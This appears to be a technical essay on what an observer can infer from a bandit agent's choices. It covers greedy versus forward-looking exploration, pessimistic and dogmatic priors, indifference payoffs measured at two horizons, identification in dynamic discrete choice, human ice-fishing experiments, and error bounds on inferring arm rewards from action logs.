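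An agent can come to undervalue an arm without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered a learner who samples an arm less after a bad start. The arm's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average was positive but only one more if it was negative. The expected average of all its draws is −0.141, and about 58% of learners end up with a negative average. If the later payoffs average zero, a first average of 1 shrinks to 1/6 after ten more draws, whereas a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more.

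Whether an observer should assume that abandoned arms are better than the agent thinks depends on how the agent forms its estimates. If the agent takes plain averages, the observer should make this correction, because after one failure the agent's average is 0, while the observer's best estimate is 1/3. But Denrell proved that a Bayesian learner with an accurate prior has no bias on average, even though most such learners finish below their prior expectation when good early results lead them to sample more.

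Both halves of that result appear in the abandonment example. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the agent abandons 69% of arms, and its estimates of their success rates average 0.36. It keeps the other 31%, whose success rates average 0.81. The weighted average of the two is 0.5, the prior expectation. So the observer should trust a Bayesian agent's low opinion of an arm if the agent's prior was fair. The observer should still expect to be wrong about some arms, because 28% of those the agent abandoned were better than the one it kept.

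Denrell cites evidence for the effect in people beyond bandit tasks: experiments on risk-taking, work on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and field data on the risks that executives take. *The road not taken* applies the idea to impressions of other people. Someone who avoids a colleague for seeming unfriendly never has the pleasant conversation that might have changed their mind. The paper argues that people often care more about having a good time than about testing their impressions. An observer who sees the avoidance learns about a first impression, which may be a poor guide to how the two would get on.

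The hot stove effect is only part of the explanation, though. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested it with options whose value changed during the task. When people saw only the payoff of the option they chose, they picked the better option in the later part of the task 67% of the time after a decline and 44% after an improvement. The hot stove effect predicts this difference, because someone who has left an option can't see it getting better. But when people saw both payoffs, the rates still differed, at 64% and 52%. By simple subtraction of the two gaps, missing information explains about half of the original difference. Some people were evidently slow to return to an improved option even though they could see its payoffs.

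### How common are these failures?

An example in which one unlucky pull misleads a learner may seem contrived. If learners failed only through such bad luck, an observer could ignore these failures whenever the agent had a reasonable amount of experience.

In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) showed that early experience gives a greedy agent only limited protection against abandoning the better arm. In their model, the agent starts with $N_0$ results from each of two arms. When the gap between the arms is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the agent never pulls the better arm again with a probability of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so quadrupling the initial data only halves this guaranteed minimum. The agent can abandon the better arm when that arm looks somewhat worse than it is and the other arm's results are close to its true success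 rate. If abandonment required every early result from the better arm to be a 0, its probability would shrink exponentially. With a success rate of 0.6 and sixteen results, it would be less than one in a million.

The result also covers agents that aren't strictly greedy. Banihashem and colleagues let an agent score an arm anywhere within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of its average reward after $n$ results, where $\eta$ is a fixed number. Pessimists, who score arms at the bottom of that range, have the same guaranteed minimum chance of failure as greedy agents. For optimists, who score at the top, the chance of failure falls exponentially as $\eta$ grows but doesn't vanish unless $\eta$ grows with the logarithm of the horizon, as it does for a UCB agent. If a UCB agent has nearly stopped pulling an arm over a long game, the arm is very probably worse.

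Banihashem and colleagues give a lower bound, with no unspecified constants, on the probability that a greedy Bayesian agent never tries an arm. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.7 from one arm and 0.5 from another, its prior is accurate, and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then the probability that it never tries the second arm is at least 0.2, the difference between the two expectations.

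The proof uses the agent's expected difference between the arms, which starts at 0.2. Under Bayesian updating, its average value stays at 0.2, including at the moment when the agent first switches or, if it never switches, at the end of the game. A greedy agent switches only when the difference is zero or less. If it never switches, the difference is at most 1. The average can therefore be 0.2 only if the agent has at least a 20% chance of never switching.

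The model in that paper describes a crowd of customers, each of whom reads all the earlier reviews, makes one choice and leaves a review. The customers need not be short-sighted to choose greedily, because each has a horizon of one, where the greedy and forward-looking thresholds are the same. When a thousand customers pass over a product, their choices are much closer to one verdict repeated than to a thousand separate verdicts, because they all relied on the same few early reviews. A small share of optimistic customers can prevent this by supplying the missing reviews.

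Greedy agents don't always get stuck on a worse arm, and it is useful for an observer to know when they can. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) studied agents that know something about how the arms' rewards are related. They found that a greedy agent can get permanently stuck on a worse arm exactly when the problem contains a "decoy", which is a set of rewards, consistent with what the agent knows about the problem's structure, in which that arm has its true reward but is the best arm.

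For example, suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.4 and arm B has an average reward of 0.6. If the agent knows only that each average lies between 0 and 1, it can't rule out that B's average is 0.2, however many times it pulls A. If it also knows that the two averages add up to 1, it can learn from pulling A many times that B's average is 0.6, and it switches to B without exploring.

When there is no decoy, any learner that stops pulling arms it has clearly identified as worse will end up mostly pulling the best one. The observer can then treat the arms the agent has abandoned as inferior without knowing whether the agent plans ahead, but still needs to know what the agent knows about the arms. But decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy agents fail in almost all instances of several widely studied kinds of bandit.

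An observer can learn something from a greedy agent's final choice even when the agent fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves that, with two arms of different mean reward, a greedy agent switches only finitely many times. Its estimate of the abandoned arm then stays fixed below the true mean of the arm it keeps. The observer can therefore put an upper limit on the agent's estimate of the abandoned arm, but not on that arm's true mean.

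### Risk, cost and unawareness

The eight agents differ in only three ways, and real agents may stay away from an arm for other reasons.

One of these is risk aversion. Suppose the arms pay in dollars and the agent values money at its square root. A known arm pays \$1, and the agent gives an untested arm a 60% chance of paying \$2. An agent that considers only this round compares 1 with $0.6\sqrt{2} = 0.85$ and stays with the known arm, although the untested arm has the higher expected payment. Banihashem and colleagues point out that their pessimistic agents could equally be risk-averse, since both kinds of agent score an uncertain arm below its average. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell pessimism from risk aversion.

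Risk aversion is a weaker explanation for why a forward-looking agent doesn't try an arm, because a failed trial loses only one round's reward. For example, an agent with ten rounds left might know one arm that pays \$1 a round and have an untried arm with a 30% chance of paying \$2 a round and a 70% chance of paying nothing. If it tries the new arm once and then keeps the better one, it ends up with \$20 or \$9, instead of a certain \$10. Under square-root utility, the gamble is worth 3.44 and the certain \$10 is worth 3.16, so this fairly cautious agent still tries the arm.

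Trials may also cost something besides the lost payoff, such as a long walk or an hour spent learning how a new machine works. If the first pull has an extra cost of $c$, a forward-looking agent needs

$$p > \frac{s+c}{T(u-s)+s}.$$

The one explorer among the eight agents has $p = 0.3$, so it would not try the arm if the cost $c$ were more than 2.3. An observer who overlooked that cost would conclude that the agent disliked the arm.

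Or the agent may not know the arm exists. It then makes the same choices as an agent that is certain the arm is bad, but telling it about the arm could change its choices at once, which wouldn't happen with an agent whose low opinion is settled. If the observer thinks half of all agents are unaware of the arm, $q$ in the eight-agent example falls from 1/4 to 1/8. The probability that an agent who never tried the arm would like it is then 7/15, close to the initial 1/2.

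### Pessimism that the agent never tests

In the trial formula, the forward-looking threshold falls towards zero as $T$ grows, so an agent with a long enough horizon should find any nonzero chance worth testing, even 1%. An observer may therefore be able to rule out a low prior by watching a patient agent with a very long future.

The formula assumes that the agent can go back after a bad trial. Suppose instead that the agent thinks a bad arm would end all its rewards, as someone with a suspected serious allergy might think about a food. Trying the arm is then worth $puT$ and staying is worth $sT$. The horizon $T$ cancels, so the agent tries the arm only if $p > s/u$. This is also the greedy agent's threshold, so an agent with perfect foresight that fears permanent harm makes the same choice here as one with no foresight, however long the game.

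Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a much more general version. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and chooses whatever maximises its expected future reward. They gave it a "dogmatic prior", under which it follows a fixed policy and strongly believes that any departure from it will bring zero reward forever.

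The construction mixes two hypotheses. Under the first, the world behaves as the agent would otherwise expect. Under the second, the world behaves the same way until the agent departs from the policy, and then never gives reward again. The second hypothesis has a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that Leike and Hutter can choose freely.

As long as the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their weights never change. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the feared world keeps a weight of 91%. The agent therefore expects at most 0.09 per round from departing, and it will stay with the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 per round from it. The agent's belief is false, but it has no reason to doubt that belief, and its behavior is optimal given what it believes.

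*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling one bandit arm forever without exploring, as long as that arm's expected reward isn't zero. An observer can conclude only that the agent expects some reward from its arm. The agent could value what the other arms deliver very highly and still never pull them.

Leike and Hutter show that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some prior. An observer who runs a planner backwards and allows any prior can therefore explain any record of choices without assuming anything about the agent's tastes. To learn about utilities, the observer must rule out some beliefs as too strange, but can't tell from the choices which ones to rule out.

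These priors are deliberately extreme, and few people believe that a new restaurant will ruin every later meal. The trap also depends on the agent exploring only when it expects to gain from it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method such as Thompson sampling eases the problem. A Thompson sampler that gave an untested arm a 5% chance of being the best in each of a hundred rounds would have a more than 99% chance of pulling it at least once. An observer who knew that an agent used Thompson sampling, and saw it never pull an arm in a hundred rounds, could be confident that the agent gave the arm a less than 5% chance of being the best.

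## What evidence separates greediness from a low prior?

Omar and Lena would both enjoy the restaurant next door, but they need different advice. Good news about the restaurant might persuade Omar to try it. Lena already thinks well enough of it, but she would need to consider how trying it now could improve later Fridays. A friend who has only seen them stay away can learn more by watching what they do when their usual place gets worse or when they have more dinners left.

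### The payoff at which an agent is indifferent

Suppose again that a known arm always pays $s$, and that an untested arm always pays $u$ with probability $p$ and otherwise always pays 0. With $T$ rounds to play, a trial gains a forward-looking agent $pT(u-s) - (1-p)s$. Instead of asking how large $p$ must be for a trial, we can ask how good the known arm must be to prevent one. Setting the gain to zero and solving for $s$ gives the indifference payoff:

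$$s^* = \frac{pTu}{1+p(T-1)}.$$

The agent tries the untested arm if the known arm's payoff $s$ is below the indifference payoff $s^*$, and stays with the known arm if $s$ is above it. A greedy agent compares $s$ with $pu$, so its $s^*$ equals $pu$ at every horizon.

The forward-looking formula can also be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{s^*}{u-s^*} = T \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A forward-looking agent with ten rounds to play therefore behaves like a greedy agent that puts ten times the odds on the arm being good, so one measurement at one horizon can't separate greediness from a low prior. For example, if $u = 2$ and there are ten rounds to play, a greedy agent with $p = 0.3$ (odds of 3 to 7) and a forward-looking agent with $p = 0.041$ (odds of 3 to 70) are both indifferent when the known arm pays 0.6.

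| Rounds to play | Greedy agent, $p = 0.3$ | Forward-looking agent, $p = 0.041$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.95 |

In a long game, the forward-looking agent loses very little from a failed trial compared with what it would gain from a success, so its indifference payoff approaches 2, the value of the good outcome.

For the diners, a bad dinner is worth 2 instead of 0, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. With ten dinners to come, Omar would try the restaurant next door if his usual dinner fell from 6 to below 4.4, and Lena would if hers fell below 4.8, a difference their friend would hardly notice. With thirty dinners to come, Omar's indifference payoff rises to 6.3, so he goes next door even if his usual dinner is still worth 6, while Lena's indifference payoff is still 4.8.

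### Measuring at two horizons

Taking reciprocals turns the formula into a straight line:

$$\frac{1}{s^*} = \frac{1}{u} + \frac{1-p}{pu}\cdot\frac{1}{T}.$$

An observer who measures $s^*$ at two horizons can draw the line. Its intercept gives $u$, and its slope then gives $p$. For the forward-looking agent above, $s^*$ is 0.6 at ten rounds and 1.62 at a hundred. The reciprocals are 1.667 and 0.617, so the slope is $1.05/0.09 = 11.67$ and the intercept is 0.5, which gives $u = 2$ and $p = 0.041$.

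For the greedy agent, the line is flat at $1/(pu)$. The observer learns that $pu = 0.6$, but data from more horizons won't show whether the agent thinks it has a 30% chance of something worth 2 or a 60% chance of something worth 1.

The horizons should be far apart. Suppose the observer measures $s^*$ correctly in a ten-round game but is off by 5% in a hundred-round game. The estimate of $u$ is then between about 1.87 and 2.14. If the longer game has only twelve rounds, the same 5% error puts the estimate anywhere from 1.04 to 12.6.

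Measuring $s^*$ also takes several choices, because each one shows only whether the known arm's reward is above or below $s^*$. If the observer starts with a range from 0 to 2 and halves it each time, six choices narrow it to about 0.03. Whenever the agent tries the unknown arm, the observer needs a new one that the agent regards the same way. If the value of the bad outcome is also unknown, the observer has three quantities to recover and needs a third horizon.

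A flat line doesn't prove that the agent is greedy. An agent that plans five rounds ahead treats a game of ten rounds and a game of a hundred alike. So, very nearly, does an impatient agent. If each round is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, the agent behaves as if the game had

$$\frac{1-\delta^T}{1-\delta}$$

rounds. With $\delta = 0.5$ that is 1.998 rounds in the short game and 2 in the long one. To tell either agent from a greedy one, the observer has to include a game with a single round, where looking ahead is useless. With $p = 0.3$ and $u = 2$, the impatient agent's indifference payoff rises from 0.6 in a one-round game to 0.92 in a ten-round game, while the greedy agent's stays at 0.6.

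In an endless game, the expression for the number of rounds becomes $1/(1-\delta)$, and the indifference payoff becomes

$$s^* = \frac{pu}{1-\delta(1-p)}.$$

Raising the known arm's payoff until the agent stops exploring measures the Gittins index the agent assigns to the untested arm. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ assigns the same index as a patient agent with ten rounds to play, and $\delta = 0.99$ corresponds to a hundred rounds. At $\delta = 0$ the index is $pu$.

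### Tests that change something else

An observer who can intervene has other options. The table compares the two agents with a third that wouldn't like the unknown arm, because even the arm's good outcome is worth only 0.5 to that agent. The known arm gives a reward of 1 and there are ten rounds, so all three agents avoid the unknown arm at first.

| What the observer does | Greedy, $p = 0.3$ | Forward-looking, $p = 0.041$ | Would not like the arm |
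|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the agent that the arm is good | Switches | Switches | Stays |
| Elicits its belief | 30% | 4% | Could be anything |
| Offers information that arrives after this round's choice | Pays nothing | Pays up to 0.37 | Pays nothing |
| Cuts the known arm's payoff to 0.55 | Tries the arm | Tries the arm | Stays |
| Extends the game to 100 rounds | Stays | Tries the arm | Stays |

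Telling the agent for free that the arm is good tests only its taste. Its prior and foresight no longer matter, and it switches if it prefers what the arm gives. Offering to sell the agent this information tests its foresight, as long as the information arrives too late to affect the current choice. With probability 0.041, the information would gain the forward-looking agent 1 in each of the last nine rounds. Neither a greedy agent nor an agent that wouldn't like the arm would buy it at any price, so the observer needs at least two of these tests to tell the three agents apart.

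Asking the agent what it believes is the simplest test, but people may answer carelessly or rationalise what they have already done. Betting gives them a reason to answer accurately. The observer offers a choice between two tickets, one that pays if the arm is good and one that pays with a known probability $q$, and varies $q$ until the agent is indifferent. That value of $q$ equals $p$, the agent's probability that the arm is good. The payment must come at once, or a greedy agent won't care which ticket it holds. The observer must also reveal the arm's quality whichever ticket the agent picks. Otherwise a forward-looking agent might choose the ticket on the arm to find out how good it is.

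An imposed trial works like free information when one pull reveals everything about the arm. When the arm is noisy, the agent's response to the trial also shows how firmly it holds its opinion. Suppose the known arm gives a reward of 0.6 and each pull of the other arm gives 1 or 0. A greedy agent with a uniform prior expects 0.5 from the other arm and avoids it. A forward-looking agent with a pessimistic prior, as if it had already seen eight failures and no successes, expects 0.1. It would need thirteen successes in a row to prefer that arm, so it also avoids it in a ten-round game.

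The experimenter now makes each agent pull the arm once, and it pays 1. The greedy agent's estimate rises to 0.67 and it switches, while the pessimist's rises only to 0.18 and it goes back. If the pull had paid 0, both would have gone back and the experimenter would have learned nothing. (The Horizon Task combines an imposed trial with a change of horizon.)

### What people expect from arms they never tried

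*Why so gloomy?* (Guo and Yu, 2018) examined whether people avoid untested options because they expect little from them. (Dalin Guo is a cognitive scientist, not the Guo of the inverse bandit paper.) 107 students played 200 short games, each with four arms and 15 rounds, presented as an ice-fishing contest with a hole for each arm. At the end of each game, 32 of the students also estimated the success rates of any holes they had never fished.

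The games came in four blocks of fifty, one block per lake. The average success rate was 0.67 on two lakes and 0.33 on the other two, and success rates varied a lot or a little between holes, depending on the lake. Before each block, the students read whether fish were abundant and how much the holes varied, and saw the catch from ten attempts at each of twenty spots. This information gave them good grounds for an accurate prior.

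Their estimates were nevertheless significantly too low on three of the four lakes, all except the one with few fish and little variation. The estimates also didn't differ significantly between lakes, so people were most pessimistic where fish were plentiful. Guo and Yu conclude that people don't adjust their prior to what they know about the environment. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 32 people, especially since the difference in estimates between rich and poor lakes was fairly close to significant ($p = 0.09$).

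The low estimates might also have come from how the researchers asked. People may understate how good the holes they passed over were, or may have passed them over because they looked bad. Guo and Yu reply that neither bias would explain why people underestimated more on the rich lakes. But people would also produce that pattern if they gave roughly the same fairly low number every time, without thinking about the lake.

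The students' choices provide a second source of evidence, though what they show about the prior depends on how the observer thinks people learn. Guo and Yu fitted three learning models, all with a version of the softmax rule:

- In the fixed belief model, the person correctly assumes that success rates stay the same throughout a game.
- In the dynamic belief model, the person thinks that any arm's rate may be redrawn from the prior on any round, so old results count for less.
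- In a simple reinforcement learning model, the person moves an arm's estimate part of the way towards each new result.

The dynamic model gave the students' actual choices an average probability of 0.418, compared with 0.404 for reinforcement learning and 0.386 for the fixed model. Random guessing would give 0.25. The fitted prior in the dynamic model was about the same on every lake, like the students' own estimates. In the fixed model, the fitted prior rose and fell with the true averages. An observer who assumed that the students believed the rates were fixed would have concluded from the same choices that they adjusted their expectations sensibly to each lake.

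A low prior can also make up for other weaknesses, such as noisy choices. In Guo and Yu's softmax rule, the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to its estimate raised to a power $b$. With $b = 6$, a person who estimates one arm at 0.7 and expects 0.67 from each of three untried arms chooses the first arm only 30% of the time. If she expects 0.4 from each untried arm, she chooses the first arm 91% of the time. In Guo and Yu's simulations, softmax players with fixed beliefs earned most when their prior was well below the true average, and those with dynamic beliefs did best with an even lower prior.

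*Human learning and decision-making in the bandit task* (Guo and Yu, 2019) examines how often players leave an arm that fails after three successes in a row. With an accurate prior, both kinds of softmax player left the arm far more often than an optimal player would. When the dynamic player's prior was lowered to the level that earned it the most, it left almost exactly as often as the optimal player. The paper has the same participant numbers and test results as the earlier one, so it is almost certainly a new analysis of the same experiment, not a replication.

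### How far ahead people look

These experiments are less clear about foresight. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* used games that 451 people had played at the University of Amsterdam, twenty games each, again with four arms and 15 rounds. The Knowledge Gradient rule, which fitted best when combined with the dynamic belief model, gives each arm the score

$$m_i + (\text{rounds left after this one}) \times g_i.$$

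Here $m_i$ is the arm's expected payoff, and $g_i$ is how much one more pull is expected to raise the agent's highest payoff estimate. This is the update-myopic rule, which assumes the agent will learn from only one more pull. If one pull reveals everything about an arm, the rule gives the same indifference payoff as full planning, so the two-horizon test can't distinguish them.

The fit also points to a low prior. The fitted parameters were 0.65 and 1.05, which imply that people expected an untried arm to have a success rate of 0.38, while the true average was 0.5. This evidence suggests that people are both somewhat pessimistic and somewhat forward-looking.

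The evidence that people look ahead weakened when softmax, which the 2013 study hadn't included, was added to the comparison. In the fishing experiment, Guo and Yu found that softmax, which ignores the horizon, predicted choices better than the Knowledge Gradient did. They also found that a softer version of the Knowledge Gradient, which gives the information term an adjustable weight, only tied with softmax, predicting 44 people better and 44 worse, with no difference for 19. An observer therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the typical person was looking ahead.

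Part of the difficulty is that every game had 15 rounds. As a game goes on, the player has fewer rounds left but also knows more, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In the 2013 study, early choices looked more like those of an epsilon-greedy agent and later ones more like the Knowledge Gradient's. This is odd, because information is worth most at the start. Zhang and Yu, who ran the study, suggest that people may discount future rewards, which would make them greedier early on. Playing the same games over 5 and 50 rounds would be a better test.

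### The economists' version of the problem

Economists encountered the same difficulty in models of dynamic discrete choice, which they use to study decisions that affect later options, such as when to replace a machine or retire. The discount factor, $\beta$, is the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to this one, so an agent with $\beta = 0$ is greedy.

Suppose a worker chooses job A over job B 73% of the time. Under the softmax rule with $\alpha = 1$, A is worth 1 more to her than B, counting both present and future. Suppose also that her later choices show that A leaves her better off by 2 next period. Then

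$$1 = (\text{how much more she likes A now}) + 2\beta.$$

If $\beta = 0$, she likes A more by 1. If $\beta = 0.5$, she likes the two jobs equally. If $\beta = 0.9$, she likes A less by 0.8 and takes it only for the prospects. More observations of the same kind would make the 73% more precise but couldn't show which value of $\beta$ is correct.

Building on a result that John Rust published in 1994, Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that one can fix any discount factor $\beta$, any distribution for the random part of the agent's preferences and any utilities for one reference option, and still find utilities for the other options that fit the data perfectly. They note that Charles Manski had already shown this for $\beta = 0$, where a greedy agent with suitable utilities can reproduce the choices of any forward-looking one. In a bandit,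 for example, a greedy agent that enjoyed an arm less each time it pulled it could appear to be exploring.

To tell greediness from a low prior, the observer needs something that changes a choice's future consequences but not its immediate appeal. Economists call the assumption that such a thing exists an exclusion restriction. Suppose job A's prospects improve from 2 to 5 while the job itself stays the same, and the worker now chooses A 92% of the time. The total difference in value has risen from 1 to 2.5, so $\beta = 1.5/3 = 0.5$. The two-horizon test uses the horizon in this way, since the number of Fridays left affects what a trial could be worth later but not how tonight's dinner tastes.

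Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, proved that an exclusion restriction on immediate utility alone generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values rather than a single value. Applied researchers usually have this simpler kind of restriction in mind. Abbring and Daljord point out that Magnac and Thesmar's restriction is hard to check in practice because it concerns the difference in value between two whole sequences of choices.

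As a simplified example, suppose a change brings the agent a gain of 1 next period and a loss of 1 the period after. Its present value is $\beta - \beta^2$, so if the agent responds as though the change were worth 0.24, $\beta$ could be 0.4 or 0.6. In problems where the agent decides when to stop or start afresh, only one value of $\beta$ fits.

Abbring and Daljord list several studies that rely on this kind of variation. One used expected improvements in future video games to infer how patient console buyers were, and another used the resale price that students expected for their textbooks. A study of mobile phone plans estimated utilities from the final period, when there was no future to consider, and then inferred the discount factor from the period before. This is close to a two-horizon test with horizons of one and two rounds. Many other researchers set the discount factor to a plausible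 value such as 0.95 without testing whether people look ahead.

What the observer can infer also depends on how they assume the agent makes errors. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares two assumptions. In early inverse reinforcement learning, the agent takes its best action with a probability of, say, 0.7 and otherwise picks at random. With five actions, it then takes the best one 76% of the time, however much better that action is than the rest. Economists instead assume small random changes in how much the agent likes each action, so it makes more errors when the actions are close in value. O'Briant found that the random-action assumption leaves the rewards only partly identified and that the economists' assumption solves this. The economists' kind of noise also helps an observer find an indifference payoff, because the agent's choices approach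 an even split as the known arm's payoff approaches $s^*$.

Another approach is to restrict what the agent can care about. *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2023) estimated rewards and the discount factor together for wild vervet monkeys looking for food. The model assumed that the monkeys cared only about the type of food and the distance travelled. Monkeys foraging alone appeared to be farsighted and to value only their preferred food. When they were competing, the weight they gave to the future depended on their social rank. These estimates could be wrong if the monkeys also cared about something the model left out. For example, a monkey that avoided a distant platform for fear of predators might look impatient.

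None of these methods would distinguish Omar from Lena without further work, because they take the agent's beliefs as known. Magnac and Thesmar assume that agents correctly predict what each choice will lead to, which rules out a mistaken low prior. They acknowledge that agents couldn't always learn to make these predictions from their own experience, since nobody sees the results of choices they never make, so their agents would have to learn by watching others in the same position.

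### Beliefs that choices cannot reveal

An observer with rich enough data can recover an agent's beliefs, utility and patience together. *Plans of Action* (Piermont and Teper, 2019) considers an agent that ranks every possible plan for playing a bandit, such as "pull A, then pull B if A fails". Some plans include options with a certain outcome, which serve the same purpose as a known arm with an adjustable payoff. If the rankings meet six consistency conditions, they determine the discount factor, the agent's belief about each arm after every possible history, and its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

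The method attaches later rewards to an arm's results. Suppose the agent will pull A in any case. If it would rather receive a later prize after a success than after a failure, it thinks a success is more likely. But a greedy agent doesn't care about later prizes, so we can't infer its beliefs this way, and the theorem applies only to discount factors strictly between 0 and 1. The two-horizon test has the same limit, since it can recover only the product $pu$ from a greedy agent. This limit is why the tickets are paid out at once.

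Even complete rankings leave one part of the agent's beliefs hidden. The companion paper, Piermont and Teper's *Exploration and Correlation* (2019), shows that an agent that pulls one arm per round can reveal only what it believes about each arm separately. Suppose it thinks two arms have the same success rate, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. After a success on either arm, it gives both a 5/8 chance of succeeding next time. It may believe that the arms always succeed and fail in the same rounds, or that their results within a round are independent. Which of these it believes does not affect the value of any plan, because it never receives both results in one round.

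Some short games are exceptions. Suppose the agent expects each arm to succeed exactly once in two rounds. A success on A is worth 9 to it and a failure −9, while B's results are worth 18 and −18. One plan is to pull A first, then stay with A after a success or switch to B after a failure. If the agent thinks the arms succeed together, it expects B to succeed after a failure on A, and the plan is worth 4.5. If it thinks the arms are independent, the plan is worth −4.5. An observer can therefore infer which it believes from how it ranks plans. Piermont and Teper prove that this inference is never possible in an endless game where the order of results carries no information.

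Piermont and Teper also give the observer a way to check whether an agent learns consistently. An agent that thinks the order of results is irrelevant should consider "a success on A, then a failure on B" exactly as likely as "a failure on B, then a success on A", and likewise for longer sequences. They prove that passing every such check is necessary and sufficient for the agent's beliefs to fit Bayesian learning about arms that don't change. People who learn by the dynamic belief model would fail because they give recent results more weight. An observer could then see that the fixed belief model was wrong for them before using it to estimate their prior.

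## How precisely can utilities be recovered from actions alone?

An observer who can lengthen the game or change the known arm's payoff can measure what an agent expects from an arm. Often, though, the observer has only a log of past choices. Guo and colleagues worked out how accurately an observer can estimate each arm's mean reward from such a log. The mean reward is the arm's utility to an agent that values the reward itself.

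### Why a learner reveals more than an expert

Suppose one bandit has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and another has two that pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. An expert that already knows the better arm will pull it in all 10,000 rounds of a game, so its actions are the same in both bandits.

Now suppose the agent is learning by successive elimination. It pulls each remaining arm once in turn and keeps an average for each. It drops an arm for good when that arm's average is behind the leader's by at least twice the confidence width, which is the margin the agent allows for luck in an average of $n$ rewards. In a game of $T$ rounds, the usual width is the same as the common UCB bonus:

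$$w(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

The width shrinks with more pulls, so a smaller gap takes longer to detect. The agent drops an arm with gap $\Delta$ after pulling it about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. When the gap is 0.5, the agent drops the worse arm after about 295 pulls. When the gap is 0.1, it would need about 7,400 pulls of each arm, which is more than the game allows, so it alternates between the arms until the end. The two records look very different even though the same arm is better in both bandits.

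### A limit on any estimate

However clever the observer is, an arm that the agent rarely pulls is hard to value. Guo and colleagues proved that the expected error in an arm's estimated mean reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\, 1\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ is the expected number of pulls of that arm. The result covers arms that pay 1 or 0 with success rates between 1/4 and 3/4, and it allows the observer to know the agent's learning rule and the best arm's mean reward. An observer could always guess right by luck on a single bandit, so the theorem compares two similar ones and shows that the error must be at least this large on one of them.

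Suppose the agent pulls an arm about 100 times, and the observer wants to know whether its success rate is 0.40 or 0.431. A hundred rewards are too few to separate these rates reliably, so the agent behaves in much the same way in both cases. The proof shows that in one of the two cases, the observer's expected error is at least a quarter of the difference, or about 0.008. The formula gives a slightly weaker lower bound of 0.006.

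The same limit applies to an observer who sees every reward, because it comes from the small number of pulls rather than the missing rewards. The constant 1/16 is also optimistic. Averaging 100 visible rewards from an arm that gives a reward half the time would typically produce an error of about 0.04, well above the limit of 0.006. The bound is more useful for what it implies about how errors shrink, since halving the limit takes four times as many pulls.

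A good learner won't make those extra pulls. The number of times it pulls a worse arm grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, $T$, so the limit falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$, as Petriconi and colleagues point out. Extending the game from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million doubles the pulls of that arm and lowers the limit by just 29%. If a greedy agent abandons an arm after one unlucky pull, a longer game adds no more pulls of it.

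### Exploration that reveals nothing

Pulling each arm many times is not enough either, because the agent's choices must also depend on the rewards. Guo and colleagues give the example of an explore-then-commit agent, a low-regret agent that pulls arms at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and from then on pulls the arm with the highest average reward. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, it explores for about 464 rounds and pulls each arm about 232 times.

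With 232 pulls, the lower bound would allow an error as small as 0.004. But the agent explores at random regardless of the arms' rewards, so the observer learns nothing about those rewards from the exploratory phase. When the agent commits to an arm, the observer learns which arm performed best but not by how much.

An observer could learn a little more by watching many such agents play the same bandit. If the success rates were 0.5 and 0.45, about one agent in seven would commit to the worse arm. If they were 0.5 and 0.4, only about one in seventy would. For larger gaps, nearly every agent would commit to the better arm, and the observer would again learn only which arm is better.

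### Estimating the gap from an elimination

With successive elimination, the observer can use the moment at which the agent drops an arm. Guo and colleagues' estimator has three steps:

1. Take the arm with the most pulls as the best one.
2. For each other arm, find the agent's last pull of it and count the pulls up to then.
3. Work out the confidence width for that many pulls and double it. This is the estimated gap, and subtracting it from the best arm's mean gives the arm's estimated mean reward.

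The method works because the agent drops the arm as soon as its average is two widths behind. Just before the last pull, the difference was still less than two widths. The observer therefore knows the difference between the two averages almost exactly, without seeing either one.

For a game with two arms and 10,000 rounds, the estimates are:

| The agent drops the arm after | Confidence width | Estimated gap |
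|---|---|---|
| 75 pulls | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 300 pulls | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 pulls | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Never (5,000 pulls) | 0.06 | Probably below about 0.12 |

If the best arm's mean is 0.9, the arm that the agent drops after 300 pulls has an estimated mean of about 0.4.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's two averages after 300 pulls must differ by between 0.496 and 0.498, so the observer knows the difference the agent saw to within 0.002. Random variation in the rewards causes a much larger error, since the difference between two averages of 300 rewards can easily be 0.04 away from the true gap. An observer who saw all the rewards would have nearly the same error.

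The error in the observer's estimate of an arm's utility is roughly proportional to the gap between that arm and the best one, so the estimates are least precise, in absolute terms, for the worst arms. If the gap is half as large, the agent pulls the arm about four times as often before dropping it, which halves the typical error. In this game, the typical error is at most about 8% of the gap, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.25.

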